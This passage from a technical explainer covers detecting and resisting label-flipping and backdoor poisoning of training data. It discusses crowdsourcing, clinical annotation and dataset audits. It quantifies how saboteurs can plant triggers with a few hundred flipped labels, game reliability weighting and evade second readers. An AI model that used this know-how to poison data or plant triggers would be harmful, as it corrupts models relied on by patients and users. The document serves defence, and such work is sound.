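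Agreement did improve, but by somewhat less than those figures suggest, because they exclude comments without a clear majority. The excluded share grew after the clean-up, from 28% to 34% in the first batch and from 57% to 68% in the second. When every comment is counted, agreement rose from 0.671 to 0.757 in the first batch and from 0.597 to 0.716 in the second.

The workers the team called malicious were avoiding effort, which is much easier to detect than sabotage. Someone who chose among the three labels at random would match the majority a third of the time, so a cut-off of 0.25 catches only people who do worse than chance. Someone who answered "neither" every time would score well above the cut-off, since that was the majority label for 78% of comments in the final dataset.

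This score is even less likely to catch a saboteur. A worker whose honest labels match the majority 80% of the time would have to flip about 69% of their labels to fall below 0.25, and about 38% to fall below 0.5. Flipping 3% would lower their score from 0.80 to about 0.78, well within the range of honest workers. A cut-off high enough to catch them would also exclude many honest workers, especially those who label the difficult items.

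Agreement scores are still worth using to remove careless workers, but a good score shows only that someone usually agrees with the others.

### When several workers use the same language model

Agreement is also less informative if the workers aren't answering independently. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowd workers to collect written answers, 44 had noticed answers that came from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. The real number of affected projects is probably higher, because some researchers didn't look and others may have missed the generated answers.

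The signs they relied on most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Only completion speed is useful for checking labels, because a worker who clicks "truck" or "deer" leaves no writing to examine. The survey covered only written answers, so it doesn't show how often people use models to choose labels.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied the problem for labels. Two workers who copy from the same model will agree with each other whether or not either has looked at the item, so an ordinary agreement score rewards them for it. The team's alternative requires the project to ask a language model for its own answers. It then compares workers only within groups of items to which the model gave the same answer:

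score = (how often two workers agree on the same item) − (how often they would agree if each were answering a different item from the group)

Suppose the model marks 100 comments as toxic. A worker who copies it answers "toxic" on all of them, so their answers match another worker's about as often on different comments as on the same one. The two terms cancel and the score is close to zero. Honest workers sometimes disagree with the model, and tend to do so on the same comments as each other, which gives them a positive score.

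Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models, then added simulated cheats. Their score was the most robust of those they compared when the crowd contained different kinds of cheat. It worked provided that people agreed with each other more than the models did, after accounting for the project's own model answers. The data met this condition when the project used the same model as the cheats.

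However, the method only reliably detects people who answer some items honestly and the others at random or with a model's answer. It can't reliably detect a saboteur who works out the right label and then decides whether to flip it. The team says catching such behaviour may require checking many true answers.

Copying matters for poisoning even when nobody intends harm, because workers who copy the same model give the same labels. By the formula above, if 30% of workers copied one model, they would form the majority on about 22% of items with three labels each. On those items, the model's consistent mistakes would enter the dataset as the majority label. If the model had a trigger, some of the wrong labels it caused could enter the same way.

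### Estimating each worker's reliability with Dawid-Skene

A simple vote counts every worker equally, although some are much better than others. The standard way to account for this predates crowdsourcing. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) set out to measure how often the people who compile patient records make errors when nobody knows the true answer. The method estimates the answers and the error rates together, using each to improve the other.

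For a task with two labels, it estimates three kinds of number:

- p, the share of photographs that really show deer
- each worker's deer accuracy, which is how often they answer "deer" when the photograph shows one
- each worker's truck accuracy, which is how often they answer "truck" when it shows a truck

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label ten photographs. The method can start from the votes, so a photograph that two of the three label as a deer starts with a 67% chance of being one. The last column shows how the chances change after one round.

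| Photographs | Ana | Ben | Cal | Starting chance of deer | Chance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | deer | deer | deer | 100% | 99% |
| 4–5 | deer | deer | truck | 67% | 90% |
| 6–8 | truck | truck | truck | 0% | 1% |
| 9 | truck | truck | deer | 33% | 7% |
| 10 | deer | truck | truck | 33% | 17% |

The first step estimates the workers' accuracy from the starting chances. These add up to 5 deer in ten photographs, so p is 50%. Ana answered "deer" on photographs 1–5 and 10, whose chances add up to 4.67, so her deer accuracy is 4.67 / 5, or 93%. The same calculation gives her 73% for trucks. Ben gets 87% for both, and Cal gets 67% for deer and 87% for trucks.

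The second step uses those accuracies to update the chances for each photograph. On photograph 10, Ana answered "deer" and the other two answered "truck". The method asks how likely that combination of answers would be in each case:

if it is a deer: 0.93 × (1 − 0.87) × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.04

if it is a truck: (1 − 0.73) × 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.20

chance of deer = 0.5 × 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

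The vote had put it at 33%. Ana's answer now counts for less because she seems to call some trucks deer. The method repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing, then gives each photograph the more likely label.

With enough data, this can correctly overrule a majority. Suppose a worker who is right 95% of the time answers "truck", while two who are right 65% of the time answer "deer". If the classes are equally common, the first answer favours truck by 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1, and the other two together favour deer by (0.65/0.35)² ≈ 3.4 to 1. Truck is therefore the more likely label, with a probability of about 85%.

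The same weighting can help a saboteur. A worker who labels everything correctly except the 2% of items that carry the trigger appears to be 98% accurate. Suppose this worker labels a triggered truck "deer", while two honest workers with 85% accuracy label it "truck". The odds are 0.98/0.02 = 49 for deer and (0.85/0.15)² ≈ 32 for truck, so the method chooses deer, where a simple vote would have chosen truck. If the honest workers were 90% accurate, truck would win by 81 to 49. The danger is therefore greatest when the task is difficult and the saboteur is better at it than everyone else.

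*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that Dawid-Skene easily spotted hostile workers who always contradicted the others, but rated those who agreed with the others on most items as highly reliable. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight ways of combining labels. Dawid-Skene was among the most resistant when hostile workers gave wrong answers throughout, and among the least resistant when they mislabelled only a chosen group of items. In these targeted attacks, overall accuracy rose as the team added more hostile workers, because they labelled everything else correctly, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

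A neural network that combined the labels without giving each worker an explicit reliability score did better against the targeted attacks. Tahmasebian and colleagues also found that both kinds of attack were harder on a dataset with 20 labels per item than on one with three. A project that can't afford 20 labels could compare the Dawid-Skene result with a simple vote and have someone check the items where they differ, such as the triggered truck in the example.

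### Reliability weights for numerical ratings

The same problem arises when workers give scores instead of choosing labels. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that average workers' ratings and give more weight to those whose ratings are usually close to the average. One of their datasets contained 700 short texts, each with ten ratings for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100.

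When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69. That corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale, which is noticeable but far from a complete reversal. The attackers in this test also knew every honest worker's ratings, which few real attackers would know.

The malicious workers ended up with more weight than the honest ones because they gave normal ratings to texts where they had little chance of changing the result. That weight let them change the results for other texts.

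Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts each item's ratings by value, divides them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages, so a few extreme ratings affect only one or two groups. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It worked better, but the comparison isn't fair because the second defence requires knowing that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. The first is more realistic for most projects, though it weakens as the share of malicious workers grows. With 30% malicious workers, its squared error on a set of temperature forecasts was still 14.57, or a typical error of nearly four degrees.

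### How large a hostile minority a project can tolerate

Those results all come from particular attacks, and a different attacker might do better. A few theorems hold however the hostile workers behave, even if they collude perfectly, as long as the honest workers meet certain conditions.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the workers to be hostile. For n workers and a task with two labels, they assume that at least n/2 + 2 workers make mistakes independently of everyone else, each at a constant rate below one half. With 100 workers, that means at least 52 reliable ones and up to 48 who may do anything, and the people running the project don't need to know which are which.

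Their method starts from how often each pair of workers agrees. If two workers have error rates e₁ and e₂, then:

chance of agreeing = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2c

Here c measures how much two workers' mistakes tend to fall on the same items. Two independent workers who are each wrong 10% of the time have c = 0 and agree on 82% of items, while two who make exactly the same mistakes agree on every item. Since the reliable majority must have c = 0 with everyone, only one set of error rates fits the observed agreement, and the method finds it approximately.

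Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that these estimates approach the true error rates as the workers label more items in common, but halving the proven bound on the estimates' error takes 256 times as many shared items.

The main difficulty with a rare trigger is that the theorem concerns each worker's average error rate. A saboteur who mislabels 1% of items has a low error rate, so a perfect estimate would rank them among the best workers. Collusion between saboteurs might still show up in c. Two workers who mislabel the same 1% of items in the same way and get the rest right agree on 100% of items, whereas two independent workers with the same error rate agree on about 98%. But honest workers also make the same mistakes on blurred or misleading pictures, so such high agreement would justify a closer look without proving an attack. These shared honest mistakes also violate the assumption that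 workers make mistakes independently.

Steinhardt and colleagues allow for a majority of hostile workers. Workers rate the quality of items, and a manager wants to select the best ones. The reliable workers are a share r of the total and must roughly agree with the manager, while the others can collude and know how the reliable ones behave. The method looks for large groups of workers with similar ratings. There can be at most 1/r separate groups as large as the reliable one, so the manager rates a few items and checks which group's ratings match.

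The manager's own ratings are essential. If fewer than half of the workers are reliable, a hostile group could copy their pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, and nothing in the workers' answers would show which group was honest. With those ratings, the amount of work per person doesn't grow with the number of workers or items, provided the two grow together. For a selected share s of the items and a permitted loss of average quality ε, the required numbers grow in proportion to:

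ratings per worker: 1 / (s × r³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1 / (r × s × ε)) / (s × ε²)

A later paper, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), also presents a method that can handle more than half of the workers being hostile. For tasks with K possible labels, the method can in principle work when all but K² of the workers are hostile, which would be 96 out of 100 for a two-label task. It assumes that honest workers do better than chance and that hostile workers can't see the honest workers' answers. According to the paper, the number of hostile workers it can handle depends on what other information the project has.

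The guarantee from Steinhardt and his co-authors has the same limitation as Kleindessner and Awasthi's, because ε is an average over all the selected items. Suppose a project selects 50,000 items, each either good or bad, and sets ε to 1%. The selection could then contain 500 more bad items than the best possible one, and the attacker could have chosen all 500. That is more than the 300 flips that planted the corner-patch trigger in CIFAR-10. Reducing the number to 150 would mean setting ε to 0.3%, which would require about 120 times as many ratings from each worker.

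## Checking clinical annotation: second readers, adjudication and site audits

Specialists are scarce and expensive, so a clinical project can't have eight people label every scan. It relies on a few well-qualified readers, or on labels that already exist in reports and patient records. Most statistical methods for checking crowd workers need many labels per item, so they are of little use here. The most important check is a second person's independent opinion on the same patient.

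### How clinical labels are made

In a single read, one clinician labels each scan. In a double read, two clinicians label each scan separately, and an adjudicator, usually a more senior specialist, decides the label when they disagree.

Very large collections rarely work this way. According to the review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, huge chest X-ray datasets get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. Other labels are outcomes that a hospital records anyway. For example, in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) worked with models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital, so the label is the recorded death or survival.

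| Source of the label | Corrupted labels it can expose | Corrupted labels that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single read | None, unless someone rechecks the scan | All of them |
| Two readers and an adjudicator | Flips on scans that the other reader labels correctly | Flips that match the other reader's mistake, and wrong decisions by the adjudicator |
| Software that reads reports | Labels changed afterwards, if the project runs the software again and compares | False reports, and mistakes that the software makes every time |
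| Outcomes in patient records | Labels changed afterwards, if the project compares them with the hospital's own records | False entries in the original record |

Clinical reports and records are used to treat patients, so the treating doctors may notice a false one. A false radiology report, for example, puts the patient at risk straight away. Nobody treats a patient on the basis of a label made only for training, so a false label can go unnoticed indefinitely.

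### How often honest readers disagree

A second reader is most useful when honest readers rarely disagree, and how often they do depends heavily on the task. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists with those of an expert panel. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous.

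Finding small abnormalities is also difficult. Armato, McLennan and colleagues described a public collection of lung scans in 2011. Four radiologists marked nodules independently, then reviewed their marks after seeing the others'. Of the 2,669 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one radiologist marked, all four marked only 928, or 35%.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) say in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that radiologists disagree on 3% to 5% of cases, even on expert panels, but they cite no source. A project should measure the disagreement rate on its own task before deciding how much disagreement is unusual.

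### A reader who flips 250 labels

Suppose two readers label the same 10,000 scans as diseased or healthy and honestly disagree on 1,000 (10%). One reader then flips 250 of their own labels, spread evenly over the scans. For simplicity, assume this reader's labels were all correct before the flips, so every honest disagreement is the other reader's mistake.

On about 225 of the 250 scans, the other reader gives the correct label. The flip creates a new disagreement, and the scan goes to the adjudicator. On the remaining 25, the other reader was already wrong. The two readers would have disagreed about these scans, but now they agree on the wrong label, so nobody looks at them again. The number of disagreements becomes:

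1,000 + 225 − 25 = 1,200, or 12%

Many projects report kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. If half the scans show disease, kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.76. A slightly harder batch of scans could easily cause the same drop, so neither figure would worry anyone.

Adjudication catches far more flips than these figures suggest. If the adjudicator is always right, only 25 of the 250 flips remain in the dataset, and if the adjudicator gets 5% of the disputed flips wrong, about 36 remain. A single-read dataset keeps all 250 and has no agreement figure. A project that double-reads only a tenth of its scans to save money would send about 22 flips to the adjudicator and keep the other 228.

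The adjudicator's decisions can also help identify the saboteur. If both readers were equally accurate, the adjudicator would normally overrule each about 500 times. With the flips, the adjudicator overrules the saboteur about 710 times and the honest reader about 490 times, a gap far too large to be chance. But this comparison doesn't work if the saboteur is much more accurate than the honest reader. In the original example, the adjudicator overrules the saboteur 225 times and the honest reader 975 times. The scans on which each reader was overruled are therefore worth checking, as well as the totals. If most of a reader's overruled scans share an unusual feature, that feature may be a trigger.

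A saboteur who can predict the other reader's mistakes will get more flips through. If the other reader is wrong on 40% of the scans the saboteur chooses, 100 flips pass and disagreement rises only to 10.5%. At 50%, 125 pass and disagreement doesn't change. The worst case is a saboteur who can see the other reader's labels and agree with 250 of their mistakes. Disagreement then falls to 7.5%, which looks like an improvement. Readers should therefore not see each other's labels until both have finished.

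A dishonest adjudicator is harder to catch because the agreement figure depends only on the two readers. The adjudicator could mislabel 250 of the 1,000 disputed scans without changing that figure. A project can guard against this by sending a sample of adjudicated scans to another specialist who doesn't see the earlier decision. The section "What annotator checks can see in preference data" repeats the two-reader calculation for preference pairs, where honest disagreement is more common.

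### Medical experiments that changed only labels

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested an attack that a dishonest reader could carry out. They took 26,684 chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled for signs of pneumonia and targeted one group of patients at a time, such as women or people under 20. They changed between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia labels to "no finding" and left the images unaltered. The trigger was the patient's age or sex, which the model had to recognise from the X-ray.

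The models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, while overall performance held up. The team scored each group by fitting a curve to how much faster its rate of missed cases rose than the overall rate as they flipped more labels. A higher score means the attack affected that group more relative to patients overall. The score was 3.85 for patients under 20 and 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60. The effect also carried over to X-rays from other hospitals. When the team targeted women, the score was 3.91 on the original dataset and 3.18 and 3.12 on two others.

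These scores summarise the whole range from 5% to 100%, so they don't give an installation threshold. Flipping labels for men under 20 also harmed women under 20, so the attack wasn't very precise.

The attack that Kulkarni and colleagues describe doesn't show in the overall figures, but a hospital can find it as they did, by measuring missed cases separately for each patient group. Their claim that it is undetectable is therefore too strong. The hospital would need to know its patients' age and sex and have test labels that the saboteur hadn't touched. In the experiment, the team poisoned both the training labels and the validation labels used to monitor training, leaving only the test labels clean. A project that takes all its labels from the same readers could end up testing its model against the saboteur's labels.

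Less selective label flipping is easier to notice. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes a test without a trigger, in which some retinal scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, were labelled "healthy". Accuracy fell significantly. It stayed above a minimum the researchers had calculated in advance, but that minimum is for average accuracy, so it has the same weakness against rare triggers as the guarantees for crowd workers.

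### Medical experiments that also changed the scan or record

The other medical attacks require changing the scan, record or text as well as the label, so a reader who only assigns labels couldn't carry them out. These attacks are more relevant to staff who enter records, prepare images or export the data.

Joe and colleagues used a particular pattern of missing values in patient records as their trigger. Their models used 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. On average, 57% of the entries were missing, because staff can't measure everything every hour. Software filled the gaps with earlier or standard values, and the models also received a grid showing which values had been measured. The team reversed the label on every record that contained the trigger. They generated the pattern with a neural network trained on real records,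 so that it would look ordinary to a person checking the data.

With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the simplest of the four models gave the attacker's answer on 98% of triggered records. The full database covers 61,293 hospital stays, so 0.4% was at most about 245 records. With 2% poisoned, the models were worse than chance at telling deaths from survivals on triggered records, but their performance on ordinary records barely changed.

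The team could also aim the attack at patients weighing over 80 kg by adding the trigger to some lighter patients' records and leaving those labels correct. A reviewer who found the pattern would then see it with both right and wrong labels. But a model that isn't told which values are missing may not learn the trigger, so a developer who doesn't need that information can defend against the attack by leaving it out.

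In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They added a small black square to 40% of the training images and changed those images' labels to a chosen disease. With a square of three by three pixels, attack success reached 99.9%, and performance on clean images was about the same as without poisoning. These are the best results from any point in training, and 40% is far more than most attackers could alter. The experiment therefore shows that such a trigger can work, but not how few poisoned images it needs.

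Even a model trained on clean data gave the attacker's answer on 57% of the same triggered images when the team counted predictions made with at least 60% confidence. Requiring 90% confidence cut the clean model's rate to 27%, while the poisoned model's stayed at 99.8%, so the stricter threshold gives much clearer evidence of a planted trigger.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, attacked MedCLIP, a model that learns to match X-rays with written descriptions. MedCLIP treats any image and text with the same label as a match, so one wrong label can pair an image with many wrong descriptions. An attack that added a square patch and changed the labels worked on about 98% of images in a COVID-19 dataset but only 34% to 51% in a pneumonia dataset, depending on the network. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.05%, 0.5% and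 5% in different places, so its results can't be used to set a threshold. Its strongest attack also interferes with training, which an annotator can't do.

Jin and colleagues also point out that real medical images often contain marks that look like triggers. A reviewer can't treat every odd patch as evidence of sabotage, but can check whether scans with a particular mark have unusual labels.

In Alber and colleagues' (2025) study of language models, the attacker wrote training text rather than labels. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that they replaced 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. The misinformation was general and had no trigger, so the result is of little use for estimating how many flipped labels would plant one.

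*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says that having experts screen all of a language model's training data is impractical and far too expensive. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a database of known biomedical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a filter can protect patients after training, but it doesn't identify which labels an annotation project needs to fix.

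### How far to trust the figure of 100 to 500 samples

Abtahi and colleagues say that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, however large its dataset. The figure comes from their review of 41 studies, not from their own experiments, and much of the evidence is from general benchmarks. Their main table cites BadNets, a paper on ordinary image recognition, for medical imaging. For vision transformers, it cites a 2018 paper that predates this type of image model by two years. They list further studies in a supplement, but the figure is not a measured threshold for medical labels.

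It is a reasonable starting point for planning, since the health-record attack needed at most about 245 records. Neither end of the range is a safe limit, though, because some of the triggers described earlier worked with fewer than ten examples and others were still unreliable with 1,500. The claim that dataset size doesn't matter also goes beyond the medical evidence, because none of these experiments added clean data while keeping the number of poisoned records fixed. That test is described in "How many corrupted labels it takes, and whether to count them or take their share".

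Abtahi and colleagues state that their eight attack scenarios are hypothetical. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement, so a hospital shouldn't use it to decide how often to audit.

### Why to audit each hospital separately

One of their examples is still useful for planning an audit. In it, 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 records to a shared dataset, and someone at one hospital corrupts 250 records. The table shows what an auditor would see, assuming that 5% of honest labels are wrong and that two honest readers disagree on 10% of records.

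| | All 50 hospitals together | The affected hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share corrupted | 0.025% | 1.25% |
| Wrong labels, normally 5% | 5.025% | 6.25% |
| Disagreement between two readers, normally 10% | 10.02% | 11% |

The changes are too small to notice in the combined data but large enough to investigate at the affected hospital. If the hospitals were otherwise identical, chance would rarely move one hospital's disagreement rate by more than about 0.4 points, so a rate of 11% would stand out. But hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and readers, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Comparing a hospital with its own earlier batches partly avoids this problem.

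Auditing each hospital separately takes about as many rechecks to find the first corrupted label as randomly sampling the combined data. An auditor would have to recheck about 240 records at the affected hospital to have a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted label. Without knowing which hospital that is, they would have to recheck that many at each of the 50 hospitals, or 12,000 records in total. However, separate audits let the auditor compare error rates between hospitals and then focus the rest of the audit on the ones that look unusual.

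For the same reason, a project should compare individual readers as well as hospitals. If five people share the affected hospital's labelling equally and one of them made all 250 flips, 6.25% of that person's 4,000 labels are corrupted.

An attacker with an accomplice at each of the 50 hospitals could corrupt five records per site, which would bring the share of corrupted records at every site back down to 0.025%. Separate audits wouldn't catch this, but recruiting someone at 50 hospitals is much harder than acting alone at one.

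Privacy law is another reason for each hospital to check its own records. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European privacy rules make it difficult to analyse patient records across institutions. A hospital that does its own checking can report only how many labels it checked and how many errors and disagreements it found, without sending any patient's record elsewhere.

### What regulators ask for

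Regulators mostly want developers to document how they made their reference labels, the ones they treat as correct when testing a device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to explain how they established these labels and, if clinicians made them, how the manufacturer combined their readings and how much the readers varied. The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of readers or level of agreement, and FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

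The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they annotate and label data and to make their datasets as free of errors as possible, but it doesn't require double reading.

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that, as of late 2025, neither FDA guidance nor the EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation specifically required tests against deliberate attacks. Article 15(5) of the AI Act does require measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning "where appropriate", and the FDA's draft guidance lists it among the security risks that manufacturers should consider. But neither document specifies a test that a labelling process has to pass.

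A project can run its own test by having someone outside the reading team secretly flip known labels in a copy of the data. It can then count how many of the flipped labels reach the adjudicator and how many the site audit finds. The test should include flips on difficult scans as well as random ones, because a second reader is most likely to miss a flip when the scan is difficult.

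## Auditing a finished label set before training

The checks described so far assess annotators, so a saboteur who does careful work most of the time can pass them. A label audit searches the finished dataset for labels that don't fit their images, regardless of who supplied them. After a label-only attack such as FLIP, a truck mislabelled as a deer still looks like a truck, and an audit can use that mismatch even if nobody knows the trigger.

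An auditor must choose how to describe each image in numbers, how to score its label, and how many of the most suspicious images to delete. In October 2026, Dey and Islam varied each choice separately, then retrained the model on the remaining images to see whether the trigger still worked. Their main tests again used 1,500 label flips in CIFAR-10.

An image's features are a list of perhaps 64 or 384 numbers that describe it, usually taken from one of the last layers of a neural network. Similar images tend to get similar numbers, so features work like coordinates that place trucks near other trucks.

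### Detectors that compare an image with its label

The simplest detector finds the k images with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label:

disagreement = (neighbours with a different label) / k

A truck image labelled "deer" scores 0.95 if 19 of the 20 images nearest to it have other labels. Dey and Islam used 20 neighbours and flagged scores above 0.5. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, made the same comparison but deleted any image whose label wasn't the most common among its neighbours.

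The nearest-neighbour vote assumes that honest labels outnumber corrupted ones in every neighbourhood. Peri and colleagues therefore suggest making k, the number of neighbours, more than twice the number of corrupted examples, so that these can't win the vote even if they all lie close together. For 1,500 flips, that would mean over 3,000 neighbours, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class. A much smaller k can work if the flips are spread out. In the truck-to-deer attack, about a quarter of the trucks had wrong labels, so 20 neighbouring trucks would include about five of them on average, and the honest labels would still win.

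Another detector compares each image with the average features of every class:

score = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of the class on its label)

An image closest to its own class's average scores zero, as about 92% did in Dey and Islam's tests. A truck labelled "deer" gets a high score because it is much closer to the truck average. The detector relies on each class forming one compact group and on the averages being roughly right, even though the auditor has to calculate them from the suspect labels. In the truck-to-deer attack, about a fifth of the images labelled "deer" were mislabelled trucks. The class-average audit that Dey and Islam recommend therefore drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average, then recalculates the average.

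Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use predicted probabilities instead of distances. They divide the dataset into four parts and train a model on three of them to predict the labels in the remaining part. After four rounds, every image has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. They then calculate a threshold for each class j:

t_j = average predicted probability of class j among the images labelled j

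An image with a different label is a suspected error if its predicted probability for class j is at least t_j. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. Suppose images labelled "truck" have an average truck probability of 0.9, which sets the truck threshold. An image labelled "deer" with a truck probability of 0.93 is then a suspected error, while one with 0.85 isn't. Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about some classes than others.

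Northcutt and colleagues used Confident Learning to estimate that 645 missile pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had the broader label "projectile". They also proved that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions, including that the chance of a mistake depends only on an image's true class. That assumption is reasonable for an annotator who confuses missiles with projectiles, but not for an attacker who chooses particular truck images to mislabel. Confident Learning may still flag the attacker's labels, but the proof doesn't cover them.

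### Detectors that look for an unusual group within a class

Other detectors search all the images with one label for a minority with unusual features, rather than checking whether each image fits its label. The features come from a model trained on the suspect data. Researchers developed these detectors for attacks that also put the trigger in the training images.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that reduces the features to a few dimensions and divides each class into two groups of similar images. It produces two groups even when a class is clean, so the auditor has to decide whether one of them is corrupted. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes divided roughly in half, so a much smaller group is suspicious, as is a clear gap between the groups. A slower but more direct test is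 to retrain the model without the suspicious group, then use it to classify that group. If it classifies most of the images labeled "deer" as trucks, their labels are probably wrong. The method assumes that corrupted images form their own group and make up less than half of the class.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which corrupted images stretch the class. They subtract the class average m from each image's features f, find the direction v in which the class varies most, and score how far each image lies along it:

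score = ((f − m) · v)²

They delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of corrupted ones they expect, and retrain. They prove that the score separates the two groups if the corrupted images are far enough from the honest ones:

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the corrupted share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. The averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is corrupted and about 24σ apart when 1% is, so the proof covers rare corrupted images only if they are very unusual.

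*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed that the spectral method can fail in practice. With a one-pixel trigger, 125 poisoned images gave 63% attack success. When there were between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the method deleted honest images instead of poisoned ones, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence.

The method fails when honest images vary a lot in a direction unrelated to the attack. Suppose honest images typically vary by 100 units in brightness and 2 units in a second feature, and the corrupted images differ from the average by 15 units in the second feature. The direction of greatest variation is brightness, so the method does not detect the corrupted images. If the auditor divides each feature by its normal variation, the corrupted images lie 7.5 units from the average in the second feature, while honest images typically lie about 1 unit away.

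SPECTRE does this rescaling. It first reduces the number of dimensions, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate reliably how 4,096 features vary together. It then estimates the average and variation of the honest images with statistics that limit the influence of outliers, rescales all the images accordingly, and gives each one a score:

score = hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

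The rescaled features are h, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. The identity matrix I is roughly what S would be if every image were clean, and ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Q therefore gives the most weight to directions with more variation than expected. If α is zero, every direction counts equally, and if it is very large, only the direction with the largest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. They adapted the score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which introduced it to catch outliers in several directions at once. In one test with 250 poisoned images, the score missed 30 with α = 4, compared with 69 and 97 at the two extremes.

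Like the spectral method, SPECTRE assumes that the auditor can estimate how many images are corrupted, since it deletes 1.5 times that number.

Jha and colleagues tested all three methods against their label-only attack on trucks. The table gives attack success after each defence, using the wave-pattern trigger:

| Defence | 150 flips | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
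| None | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Activation clustering | 10.8% | 55.6% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 11.7% | 58.8% | 85.3% | 98.4% | 79.4% |
| SPECTRE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures gave almost no protection with up to 1,000 flipped labels. SPECTRE nearly removed the trigger at every number of flips, and Jha and colleagues recommend it.

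### Why the choice of features matters so much

Dey and Islam measured how well each detector separated flipped from honest labels using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

They kept the detector, the images and the flipped labels the same, and changed only the features. These are the results for nearest-neighbour disagreement on the dog-to-cat attack:

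| Source of the features | Labels the network trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned model | The suspect labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder | None | 0.967 |
| The same kind of network as the poisoned model | Correct labels | 0.995 |

The detector was barely better than guessing when it used the poisoned model's own features. Training adjusts a network until it predicts nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. To predict "cat" for a mislabelled dog, the network has to give that picture features like a cat's. The picture's nearest neighbours are then cats labelled "cat", so its label looks correct. Jha and colleagues observed the same process in their truck experiments, where the features of the images with flipped labels merged with those of the target class during training.

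The result with correct labels shows that this kind of network can learn features good enough for finding label errors. It is only a control, because a project that already had correct labels wouldn't need an audit. A project can use DINOv2, however. It learned from images without labels, and Dey and Islam kept it frozen (they didn't train it further), so the flipped labels couldn't affect its features.

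In earlier work, Peri and colleagues removed 799 of 800 poisoned images while losing only 0.6% of the clean ones, but their features came from a network trained only on clean data. They also faced a different kind of attack, which altered the images and left them with labels that looked right.

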